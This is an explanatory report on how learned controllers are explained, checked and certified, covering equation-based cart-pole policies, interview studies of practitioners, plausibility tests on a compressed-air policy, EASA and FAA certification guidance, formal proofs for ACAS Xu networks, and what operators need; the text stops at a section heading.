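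Only the equation-finding method went on to a real cart, built with a cheap ultrasonic distance sensor and a low-cost angle sensor. A person drove the cart with a game pad to produce about 17,000 transitions. Because the sensors were noisy and did not measure velocities, the method could choose among 50 inputs, five quantities at each of the last ten steps. The first controller it produced balanced the pole:

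u = 25θ(t) − θ(t−9) / (0.65 + θ̇(t−8)) + x(t−7) + ẋ(t−1).

Hein and colleagues call this equation interpretable, and it is, with some work. When the pole is turning slowly, the fraction is about 1.5 times the angle nine steps ago. Subtracting it from 25θ(t) leaves roughly 23.5 times the present angle plus 1.5 times the change in angle over nine steps, which an engineer would recognise as a proportional term and a weak derivative term. But the fraction grows without limit as the angular velocity approaches −0.65, so the engineer would want to know whether the sensor can report such a value. It is harder to see why the equation uses the cart's position from seven steps earlier.

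Nobody tested whether engineers can read any of these policies. The work assumes that short equations and small rule sets are readable and looks for good controllers among them.

### What people in these jobs ask for

Researchers asked practitioners what they need in three interview studies, but few of the interviewees were control engineers. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) interviewed 36 people from Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and covered industrial machine learning in general. Data scientists were the largest group (19 according to the paper's text, 11 according to its table), and only one interviewee was a domain expert, someone who knows the process itself.

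*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with ten people who use explanations in their work on reinforcement learning. The interviewees worked on recommender systems, games, research, a wind farm and autonomous driving. Only the last two involve controlling a physical system.

The third study has the setting closest to a process plant. For *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) held a pilot interview and four main interviews at REHAU, which makes plastic edge bands and window products. The interviews concerned an assistant that REHAU was planning but did not yet have for its extruders, machines that melt plastic and press it into shape. Eight adjustable parameters affect the pressure in the extruder in strongly nonlinear ways. The assistant would at first recommend settings to an operator and might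 later adjust the machine itself.

Despite these differences, people often want help telling a fault from a good decision they don't understand. One of Wu's developers said that an odd action might be a mistake or "correct but sophisticated", and that watching the agent was not enough to tell which. A process engineer at REHAU would study all the recommendations that went wrong, but not all the others. Many of the data scientists at Siemens and elsewhere already used saliency maps and similar methods to trace errors.

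Engineers also want explanations in terms they already use. Decker and colleagues found broad agreement that industrial projects depend on cooperation with domain experts, and that without it a data scientist may need months to learn what the data mean. Explanations help the two communicate only if they use the domain expert's language. For a vibrating machine, this might mean explaining a model in terms of frequencies even though it learned from raw measurements over time. The sample included only one domain expert, however, so this is mostly what data scientists believe domain experts want.

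Developers worry that an explanation may be more sensible than the policy it describes. Wu and colleagues interviewed a developer whose tool produced the explanation that a car sped up because the next traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer did not believe that the policy could reason like this and suspected that the car sped up because the road ran downhill. The tool had learned to explain from people's descriptions of driving, so it produced what a person would have said. Another developer found explanations useful when a car kept hitting others in roundabouts. They suggested that the car mistook the roundabout for an intersection and could not find the traffic lights, so the team added a separate module for roundabouts.

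Wu and colleagues then tested their own tool in an experiment similar to the one with planted faults described earlier. They secretly changed ten decisions of a simulated driving policy and asked seven developers to report abnormal behaviour. The developers found 87.1% of the changed decisions with the new tool and 66.2% with an older method. The new tool had an interactive display while the older method used plain text, so the display may account for some of the difference. Nobody did the task without explanations, so it is unclear how much either tool added to simply watching the car.

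Engineers in different roles disagree most clearly about how much opacity to accept. At REHAU, the process engineer wanted a model small enough to study as a whole, with at most 15 to 20 rules for the extruder, conditions no more complex than intervals, and linear formulas for the results. The head of the data department would accept a black box that had passed rigorous statistical tests, and both interviewees from that department would give up a transparent model if it performed substantially worse. In the pilot interview, the director responsible for factory automation predicted that perhaps only data scientists would want to analyse the entire model.

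The process engineers hoped to learn from the model how the process works and then improve the process, for instance by changing the hardware. Their wish to understand the model had little to do with trust. Statistical tests can show that a black box predicts pressures well, but not which part of the extruder to change. The evidence for this disagreement is thin, because one or two people represented each role, and some of them spoke from past experience of other roles.

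Statistical testing doesn't satisfy all data scientists either. Those in the Siemens study said that explanations help them see whether a model has picked up meaningful relationships, but often not whether it is ready for use. That decision also depends on how the model behaves in conditions unlike its training data. Many of them disliked being responsible for systems that they could not test properly, and hoped that explanations would reveal weak points and relieve them of some of the burden. (Certification and safety engineers took part as well, and disagreed about whether a certifier needs to look inside a model at all.)

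Answers from one workplace may not hold in another. The REHAU interviewees saw no need to explain how the learning algorithm had placed the boundaries of its rules. In *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026), eight of eleven production planners asked for a detailed description of the algorithms that would draw up their schedules. The study covered planners and schedules rather than engineers and controllers, so it is limited evidence about control rooms, but it suggests asking the people concerned what they want explained.

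### Is the policy physically plausible?

Control engineers can judge a network without inspecting its internals by comparing its responses with what the physics requires. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for a tool factory's compressed-air supply in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. The plant has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kilowatts, and about five cubic metres of storage. The policy sets the compressors' output based on the pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the current level of each compressor.

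They trained the policy in a simulator based on two weeks of measurements. On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy kept the pressure below the 8 bar limit and lower than the installed controller did, while using about 4% less energy. One day is too little to establish the saving, and they leave longer tests to future work.

An engineer might begin with the reward, which subtracts the cost of energy, a penalty for frequent switching and a pressure penalty of

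α × max(0, p/p_ref − 1),

where p is the pressure, p_ref the reference pressure and α a constant. This penalty is zero whenever the pressure is at or below the reference. According to the printed formula, the best policy would therefore be to leave the compressors off and let the tank run empty. The trained policy does nothing of the kind, so the simulator presumably contains some constraint that the formula leaves out. Reading the formula takes a minute and raises a question that the checks on the network do not.

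Bezold and colleagues used three such checks. The first was input perturbation. They held the pressure at each of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and plotted the command. At the lower pressures, the policy supplied more air as demand rose, as it should. The response was smooth with one compressor but had jumps with three, which they interpret as additional compressors starting up. An engineer can read such a curve directly. But three of the five pressures are above the permitted limit and none is below 7.9 bar, so the curves don't show what the policy does after a large drop in pressure.

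Gradient sensitivity measures how much the command changes when one input changes slightly. For input j in state s, it is

g_j(s) = |∂π(s)/∂s_j|,

which they averaged over 800 random states. Pressure came out on top in every configuration, usually followed by the first value of the forecast. This is what an engineer would hope for, but the absolute value removes the sign. A policy that pumped harder as the pressure rose, and so burst through the limit, could receive exactly the same score.

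The third check used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides an output among the inputs using the Shapley values discussed earlier. SHAP values are signed, so they show whether each input raised or lowered the output. Low pressure and a high forecast raised it, and high pressure lowered it. These effects were nearly linear. The compressors' own levels contributed little.

That last result may be due to Bezold and colleagues computing the SHAP values for the sum of all the compressors' commands. If the level of compressor 1 led the policy to shift work from one machine to another, the changes would cancel in the sum and the level would seem not to matter. An engineer who wants to know why the wrong compressor keeps starting would need separate values for each command.

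The checks can also give conflicting results. With three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked the forecast above all the compressor levels. Both rankings may be correct, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, while a SHAP value compares the whole input with its typical values. But an engineer who has decided in advance that forecasts should matter more could pass the policy based on the gradients and fail it based on SHAP.

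To see what an implausible result looks like, they applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 first, above even the pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. The result is more encouraging for an engineer, because checking whether the ranking was plausible correctly revealed a problem with the policy. This was a mild test, though, since the poor reward after five rounds would have revealed the same problem.

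Physical intuition can also lead engineers to accept an explanation too easily. When the fixed-speed compressor was off, its level tended to push the output down, which Bezold and colleagues found counterintuitive. They suggest that even this compressor's minimum output would be too much at low demand, but they advise caution about this idea. Their explanation is reasonable, but there might have been a reasonable explanation for the opposite result too. A plausibility check is much stronger if the engineer writes down the expected sign and order of the inputs before seeing the plots.

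None of the three checks can establish stability. Suppose one controller for the simple tank has k = 0.5 and another has k = 2.5. Both supply more air when the pressure is low, and both depend only on the pressure error, so they have the same direction of response and the same ranking of inputs. With k = 0.5 the error halves at every step, but with k = 2.5 an error of 0.1 bar grows to about 0.76 bar within five steps as the pressure swings from one side of the target to the other.

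The gradient could have distinguished them, because at a single state, with its sign and in physical units, it is the controller's local gain, the k from which the engineer calculates a margin. Normalising the inputs, dropping the sign and averaging over random states remove the information a control engineer would use.

Bezold and colleagues also plotted SHAP values over time, but they varied either the demand or the pressure while holding the other constant, which leaves out the feedback of the closed loop. Their network has a memory, so its response to a given pressure can depend on what came before, and a sweep over isolated states doesn't capture that.

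*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of model-agnostic methods, which mostly explain a fixed relation between inputs and outputs. Its own method can account for the closed-loop response when fitting a surrogate, and the paper includes case studies on an inverted pendulum and a small robot that avoids obstacles. A control engineer with a simulator can also test the loop directly by raising the target pressure by 0.1 bar, measuring the overshoot and settling time, and repeating the run with longer sensor delays until the pressure no longer settles.

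## What do certifiers accept as an explanation?

A control engineer who doubts a compressor policy can keep testing and changing it. A certifier has to decide, mostly from documents, whether a policy that someone else built may enter service. For ordinary software, these documents let the certifier trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, but they rarely explain behaviour the way an attribution or a surrogate does. Learned controllers lack this traceability, and regulators are still working out what should replace it.

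### From requirement to code to test

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the first steps towards certifying an aircraft. The white paper comes from the certification working group of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and most of its writers came from companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. Engineers first define what the aircraft must do and rate how serious each function's failure would be, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". This rating determines a development assurance level, from E for harmless failures to A for catastrophic ones, and higher levels demand more rigorous work. The engineers then assign the functions to systems, write and check the requirements, build the system and verify it.

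Suppose the controller for the cart and pole were an aircraft part. One requirement might be that it pushes left whenever the pole leans left by more than 2 degrees and is not already swinging back. A programmer writes code for this and notes which requirement it meets. A tester sets the lean to 3 degrees and checks that the controller pushes left. The certifier can follow the notes from requirements to code to check that nothing is missing, and from code to requirements to check that the code does nothing extra. This second check resembles one of the three "overarching properties" that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed as a possible general basis for approval. Under that property, any part of the implementation that the intended behaviour doesn't require must have no unacceptable effect on safety.

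A test at a lean of 3 degrees is useful only if the certifier can also infer something from it about leans of 2.5 and 4 degrees. An expert interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), where XAI means explainable AI, named two assumptions behind such tests. The uniformity hypothesis is that a test result holds for a whole class of similar inputs. In ordinary code, anyone can see the class, because all leans above 2 degrees go through the same branch. The competent programmer hypothesis is that a skilled person wrote the software, so its errors will be at least partly predictable.

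Neither assumption holds for a neural network. The small network for the cart has 25 connection weights, and practically all of them contribute to every command, so no requirement can be traced to a single weight. The program around the weights only multiplies, adds and applies a curve, so a single test executes every line, and the usual measure of how much code the tests have exercised becomes almost meaningless. No branch in the code shows which other inputs a test result applies to, and no programmer chose what the network does between its training examples.

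The training examples partly replace the requirements. Delseny and colleagues point out that this makes machine learning attractive for functions that nobody can fully define, such as detecting pedestrians, but also makes it hard to show that the result is robust. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking high-level requirements down into detailed ones.

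A learned decision tree would restore some traceability to the requirements. A certifier could compare every leaf with the requirements and confirm its command with one test, because the command is constant within a leaf. But if training placed a threshold at 0.0213 radians, the certifier could not trace the choice of that value over 0.03 to any requirement. Evidence for the threshold has to come from the training data or closed-loop tests.

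### Safety cases and learning assurance

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Railways use safety cases routinely. According to Delseny and colleagues, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before anyone can apply for approval, and may add conditions on how the system operates.

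For the cart, the main claim might be that the controller keeps the pole up from every permitted start. The argument would then divide this into smaller claims:

- The training data cover the permitted starts.
- The network performs as well on new runs as on those it was trained on.
- The network does not rely on an accidental cue, such as a sensor fault that happened to occur in most of the successful runs.
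- A monitor detects unfamiliar states and hands control to a simpler controller in time.

An attribution could support the third claim but would contribute little to the others. An explanation is therefore one piece of evidence in a safety case, and its value depends on the claim it supports.

European railway rules allow three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or analysing the risk explicitly. None of these requires an explanation of how the system works internally. A supplier could in principle argue that a learned controller adds no risk compared with the controller it replaces. At the time of the white paper, however, the railway software standard EN 50128 did not recommend artificial intelligence above the lowest safety integrity level, so the supplier would have had trouble using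 this argument for anything critical.

European aviation regulators propose using learning assurance where traceability is lost. In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out what the agency expects to ask of applicants before binding rules exist. The paper defines learning assurance as all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to new data, and be robust.

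The evidence therefore shifts from code to data and training. Applicants must show that their data are correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate, that the trained model works on new data, and that the version installed on the aircraft still behaves like the one they trained. EASA calls this a W-shaped process because it adds a second V to the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for requirements and verification. But Delseny and colleagues consider it uncertain whether applicants can show that a dataset is representative, and in some cases they consider it impossible. They note that representativeness is not even well defined for images taken in an open environment.

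### What EASA asks applicants to explain

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with appropriate detail and timing, on how an application produces its results. It separates what end users such as pilots need during operation from what developers, certifiers and investigators need before and afterwards. The development side starts with eight objectives:

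| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each of them needs |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods that meet these needs |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate how much confidence its output deserves |
| EXP-05 | Have the system monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain |
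| EXP-06 | Have it monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Have it monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | Make sure the results of this monitoring are among the recorded data |

(Objective EXP-09, on recording data for use after an incident, and the later ones for end users concern investigators and operators more than certifiers.)

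Suppose a network recommends a rate of descent to a pilot, based on altitude, distance to the runway and wind. Under EXP-01, the applicant might list the data scientists who trained it, the engineers who will maintain it, the certifier and the accident investigators. Under EXP-02, their needs should cover at least three goals. The first is a stronger link between inputs and outputs, so that the certifier can see, for example, how the recommended rate changes as the aircraft nears the runway. The second is detecting bias that remains after training. If most of the recorded flights had landed into a westerly wind, the network might do worse in an easterly one. The third is the absence of unintended behaviour, such as recommending a steep dive when the distance sensor freezes.

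For EXP-03, EASA distinguishes methods that explain the whole model from those that explain a single output. Its examples for the whole model include images that strongly activate a part of the network. For a single output, it mentions local approximations and saliency maps. EASA calls these examples illustrative, because they apply particularly to networks that process images, and expects better methods to emerge from research.

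None of these three objectives sets a minimum for faithfulness. An applicant could identify the right people, describe their needs well and document a saliency method that doesn't show what drives the network. A certifier would do well to ask for the intervention test that Atrey and colleagues recommend. If the saliency map highlights the runway markings, the test is to remove them and see whether and how the output changes.

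Issue 02 is stricter about another kind of surrogate, the fast learned model that aircraft designers sometimes use in place of a slow physics simulation. If the model fully replaces the simulation, EASA expects its accuracy to match the simulation's credibility, or the applicant has to compensate for the difference. The applicant must also identify and mitigate any uncertainty that the surrogate adds. EASA could reasonably apply the same rule to a decision tree presented as an explanation of a network, since a certifier who relies on the tree is also relying on an approximation.

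The objectives from EXP-04 onwards require a warning when the network's output may be unreliable, rather than reasons for the output. Under EXP-05, the system has to monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. A check on ranges alone would miss a case where the aircraft's altitude and distance are each within the permitted range but their combination hardly ever occurred in training. The warning gives the crew a reason to be careful but doesn't tell them how the network works.

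EASA also puts explainability after learning assurance. Learning assurance is needed for confidence in a system's performance and intended behaviour, and "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical." An accurate explanation of a network's recommendation does not make the recommendation good. A certifier who reads that the network recommended a steep descent because of the wind still needs to know whether the network handles wind correctly.

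EASA also expects explainability methods to support learning assurance, for instance by revealing bias, which complicates the order. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different stages of the work. Developers can use explanations to find out what is wrong with an unreliable network, as with the undertrained compressor policy, but certifiers can rely on an explanation only after other evidence has shown that the network works.

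EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make a complex network transparent enough, so its framework includes safety risk mitigation for those cases. For supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will initially accept only systems whose learned parts are below the two highest development assurance levels, A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, the initial limit is level D. Issue 02 leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition, so a flight controller trained by trial and error in a simulator would have been outside its scope, however well someone could explain it.

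### What has changed since Issue 02

EASA has since proposed rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI published on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and is for now limited to supervised and unsupervised learning.

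The proposal was not yet law in September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that month that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning matters most here because many of the learned controllers discussed so far were trained with it. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit logic or knowledge. By Issue 02, EASA had already noticed that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

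A personal essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of the new draft. The draft still separates explanations for end users from those for developers, certifiers and investigators. It also describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An applicant who can't trace an output to a requirement can at least show that the output occurred under conditions the system was declared able to handle.

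This proxy seems weaker than the trail it replaces. Suppose the descent network recommends a dive on a clear day with light wind, well within its declared domain. The certifier can tell from the domain that the network should have coped, but not which part of the development led to the dive. The domain does help establish who is responsible, because the applicant promised acceptable performance under those conditions and can't attribute the dive to the weather.

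### Why certifiers distrust explanations

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024. All had some knowledge of both certification and explainable AI, though several knew much more about one than the other. All of them considered transparency important, which is unsurprising since they worked on the subject. They had successfully used explanation methods to find errors, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand their data.

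The interviewees disagreed about what this means for certification. Some expected explanations to have little influence, because performance thresholds already exist or because no method can describe a complex system robustly and completely. Others, especially those who had found errors this way, wanted explanations to be part of certification alongside tests and formal verification, since certification is supposed to prevent harmful defects. Even they considered explanations only a small piece of the evidence. Almost all the interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

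Fresz and colleagues conclude that explanations help developers but will have limited influence on certification, which depends on complete and correct information. This difference is reasonable, because a developer who checks ten suspicious attributions and finds one real bug has lost only time on the other nine. If a certifier relies on the same ten attributions to approve an aircraft part, each wrong one may hide a danger.

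Two interviewees described a more basic problem. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but they assume the evidence itself is correct, and no process exists for checking that. A test report is usually false only if someone made a mistake or lied, whereas an explanation method can produce false evidence even when everyone is careful and honest. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Researchers have shown how to make established methods produce almost any desired explanation, which a dishonest manufacturer could exploit.

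Therefore, either manufacturers must guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers must examine how the explanations were produced. To do that, certifiers would need to know a great deal about explanation methods.

Fresz and colleagues recruited experts through their own professional networks, covered only three countries and did not study any actual approval decisions. They expect that more interviews with similar experts would have added nothing, but they did not test this. The concern about incorrect evidence does not depend on the sample, because anyone can check whether explanation methods disagree.

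Delseny and colleagues, writing from industry, had made a similar point three years earlier. In their view, explanations in certification can give the authority confidence, if they describe precisely and correctly how the model's behaviour relates to the task. They can also help the end user operate the system. But they warned that nobody could guarantee explanations of the first kind, and that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. They suggested recreating a causal model or attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation. They also noted, much as Rudin argues, that a sufficiently complete causal model might as well replace the network.

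The white paper requires much less of an explanation meant for the end user. A pilot who has to take over from an automatic system needs to know the situation, the reason for the handover and the available actions. Delseny and colleagues say that knowing the model's internal logic is unnecessary and may even be harmful when time is short. An explanation that serves the pilot well can therefore contribute almost nothing to certification.

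### Proof without understanding

Certifiers can also accept a mathematical proof that the controller meets a requirement. The best-known example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that no turn is needed ("clear of conflict"). The original design looked up its advice in a table of over two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, to imitate the table. Together the networks took up less than three megabytes.

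In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and zero otherwise. This makes the network piecewise linear. A tiny controller shows how a proof works. Let a be how far a pole leans to the right and b how fast it is turning to the right, both scaled, and let the network compute

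h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − a), u = h₁ − h₂.

Someone wants to prove that the command u is positive, a push to the right, whenever a is between 0.4 and 1 and b is between 0 and 0.2. The sum a + b is always positive here, so h₁ = a + b. The sign of 0.5 − a is uncertain, so the proof considers two cases:

1. If a is at most 0.5, then u = 2a + b − 0.5, which is at least 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3.
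2. If a is greater than 0.5, then h₂ = 0 and u = a + b, which is greater than 0.5.

The command is positive in both cases, so the statement is true for every permitted state. Extending the requirement to leans from 0.2 upwards produces a counterexample in the first case. At a = 0.2 and b = 0, the command is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, a push to the left.

With 300 units, there are up to 2^300 cases. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a unit into two cases only when the search can't continue otherwise. Even so, some proofs took many hours.

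Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks. For 42 networks, they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. They expected that one network, after advising a weak left turn and with a large vertical separation, would either continue that advice or report "clear of conflict", but the program found a state in which it gave different advice. For most of the networks tested, the program also disproved the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Some attempts ran out of time without a result.

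Nobody had to understand the networks to obtain these results. They didn't need to know what any of the 300 units represented, or which input mattered most. They did have to understand collision avoidance well enough to write down the properties. A certifier who accepts the proof therefore has to judge whether the properties are the right ones and whether the program that proved them is sound. (Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, in which rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.)

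Such a proof covers less than a one-sentence summary may suggest. "Straight ahead" in the first property refers to certain angles and high speeds, and to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, so the proof doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away. The properties also concern single pieces of advice, while passengers and people on the ground care whether aircraft collide. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the closed loop and found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately and another aircraft that only flies straight.

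Proof and explanation can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. A proof meets the demand for correctness, which no attribution does, but it covers only the properties that someone thought to check. An explanation may suggest another property to check. If a surrogate of the descent network contains a rule about the time of day, the engineer can use a verifier to check whether the time alone ever changes the recommendation. An error in the surrogate would do little harm, because the certifier relies on the proof.

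### The FAA, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

The FAA's overarching properties don't mention explanation. Besides the rule on unneeded parts, they require that the intended functions be correct and complete, and that the system implement them correctly under foreseeable conditions. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed after training, from learning systems, which continue to change in service. An explanation of a learning system that was true at approval could become false as the system changes.

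For cars, by contrast, no authority certifies individual equipment, according to Delseny and colleagues, although each new model must conform to national and international norms. Manufacturers also adopt other standards voluntarily. ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, for instance because a braking system doesn't recognise an unusual vehicle. ISO 21448 aims to reduce the number of dangerous situations, especially unforeseen ones.

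Much of the evidence for this is statistical. In one example in the standard, engineers estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without automatic emergency braking and use that rate to calculate how many kilometres of data they need to validate a braking system. If the rate were one collision per million kilometres, the 3/N rule would require about three million kilometres without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate with the system is no higher. This evidence would support a claim about safety but would not explain individual braking decisions.

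ISO 21448 nevertheless gives explanations a more definite role than EASA's first three objectives do. According to Fresz and colleagues, it recommends analysing whether the software bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, and a manufacturer can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion. For a braking network, the criterion might be that it still brakes when the background behind a pedestrian changes. This would test the network itself. If the criterion only required a heat map to highlight the pedestrian, a network could pass because the heat map was wrong. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument much like a safety case.

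The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must provide instructions that include the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for systems that have no such ability.

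In aviation, the Act applies through the sector's own rules. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA proposes in NPA 2025-07 how to bring the Act's requirements into aviation rules. An applicant with a learned flight controller would therefore mainly follow EASA's specifications instead of applying Article 13 directly.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right suits a rejected loan application better than a valve command, which is rarely a decision about one person.

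The article also excludes critical infrastructure, meaning systems used as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Many learned controllers that directly affect the public would be excluded. If a learned controller in a district heating plant leaves a street without heat, the utility should have received information under Article 13 to help it interpret the controller's output, but Article 86 doesn't entitle the residents to an explanation.

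## What do operators and accident investigators need to be told?

An operator often has only seconds to accept, change or override a controller's command, whereas a certifier may study the controller for months before approving it. If an operator spends 20 seconds reading an explanation while two aircraft approach each other head-on at 450 knots each, the gap between them shrinks by five nautical miles, which is the minimum horizontal distance that air traffic controllers must keep between aircraft at similar heights. If one aircraft is catching up with another at only 12 knots, the gap shrinks by about 120 metres in that time.

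Operators also need different information than engineers do. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles and found that developers need to know about a model's internal operations, while end users need to know about its results or behaviour. Some air traffic control researchers use the term "operational transparency" for showing controllers what they need to stay aware of the traffic and step in on time. According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), learned methods are still far from ready for controllers to use in live operations. All the experiments described below took place in simulators.

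### EASA's objectives for explanations in operation

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 of EASA's Issue 02 cover explanations for end users, including flight crews, air traffic controllers, their supervisors and maintenance engineers.

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out how much explanation each output needs. Under EXP-11, explanations must be clear and unambiguous, so that users can perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of their task and act on them.

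EXP-12 concerns relevance. An explanation is relevant if the person who receives it can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. Suppose a system recommends turning an aircraft right "because of a conflict". This is clear, but the same reason could support a left turn. "A left turn would bring it within four miles of a third aircraft" is relevant, because the air traffic controller can check it on the radar. EASA lists other things an explanation might contain, too many for anyone to absorb during a conflict: the system's goal, the conditions assumed in training, the weight given to each factor, trade-offs between cost and risk, and the sources of the data, among others.

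Under EXP-13, the applicant sets an explanation's level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. Under EXP-14, users should also be able to adjust the level of detail if the system allows customisation. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who don't may ask for more. But users' preferences could be a poor guide to what they need, because those who trust the system too much are the most likely to miss a mistake.

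EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover the timing of explanations and extra detail on request. A system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation, so the explanation can come afterwards. Someone supervising a tank that takes an hour to fill could read a page before acting.

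EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA gives no method for doing so. This omission is serious because an operator has even less time than a certifier to discover that an explanation is false. EXP-18 requires training to include procedures for when the system reports low confidence or unfamiliar inputs, and EXP-19 requires that users be warned of unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action.

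### Understanding gained before the operation

EASA also describes "latent explainability", the understanding that users gain in training and draw on later. A pilot who learned in training that a system always gives up speed before height can work out in the cockpit, in almost no time and without reading anything, why it has just slowed down.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that could support this kind of training. After a simulated session, controllers and instructors can move along a timeline that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the resulting changes to its plan. The designers consider this detail essential for validation and building trust, but an unnecessary burden during routine work.

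With latent explainability, the user supplies the explanation and nothing on the display confirms it, a weakness that EASA doesn't discuss in this passage. If a software update changes the system's priorities, the pilot may continue to explain its behaviour by the old ones. The update would then need to include new training.

### How the need changes with automation

The need for explanations in operation depends on how the user and the system divide the work. EASA distinguishes six levels:

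| Level | What the system does | Example | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports existing work | Better display of nearby traffic | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B | Assists with decisions | Recommending a diversion | Enough to make the decision |
| 2A | Cooperates under a fixed division of tasks | Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft | Feedback on what it decides and does |
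| 2B | Collaborates and shares tasks flexibly | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and agree on a strategy |
| 3A | Acts independently but can be overridden | One person managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override it |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

Who needs an explanation, and what it must cover, depends on the level of automation. At level 3A, users don't watch the system all the time, so an explanation may also have to bring them up to date on the situation before they can judge a command. In 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." At level 3B, operators no longer need explanations, but certifiers and investigators still do.

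### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

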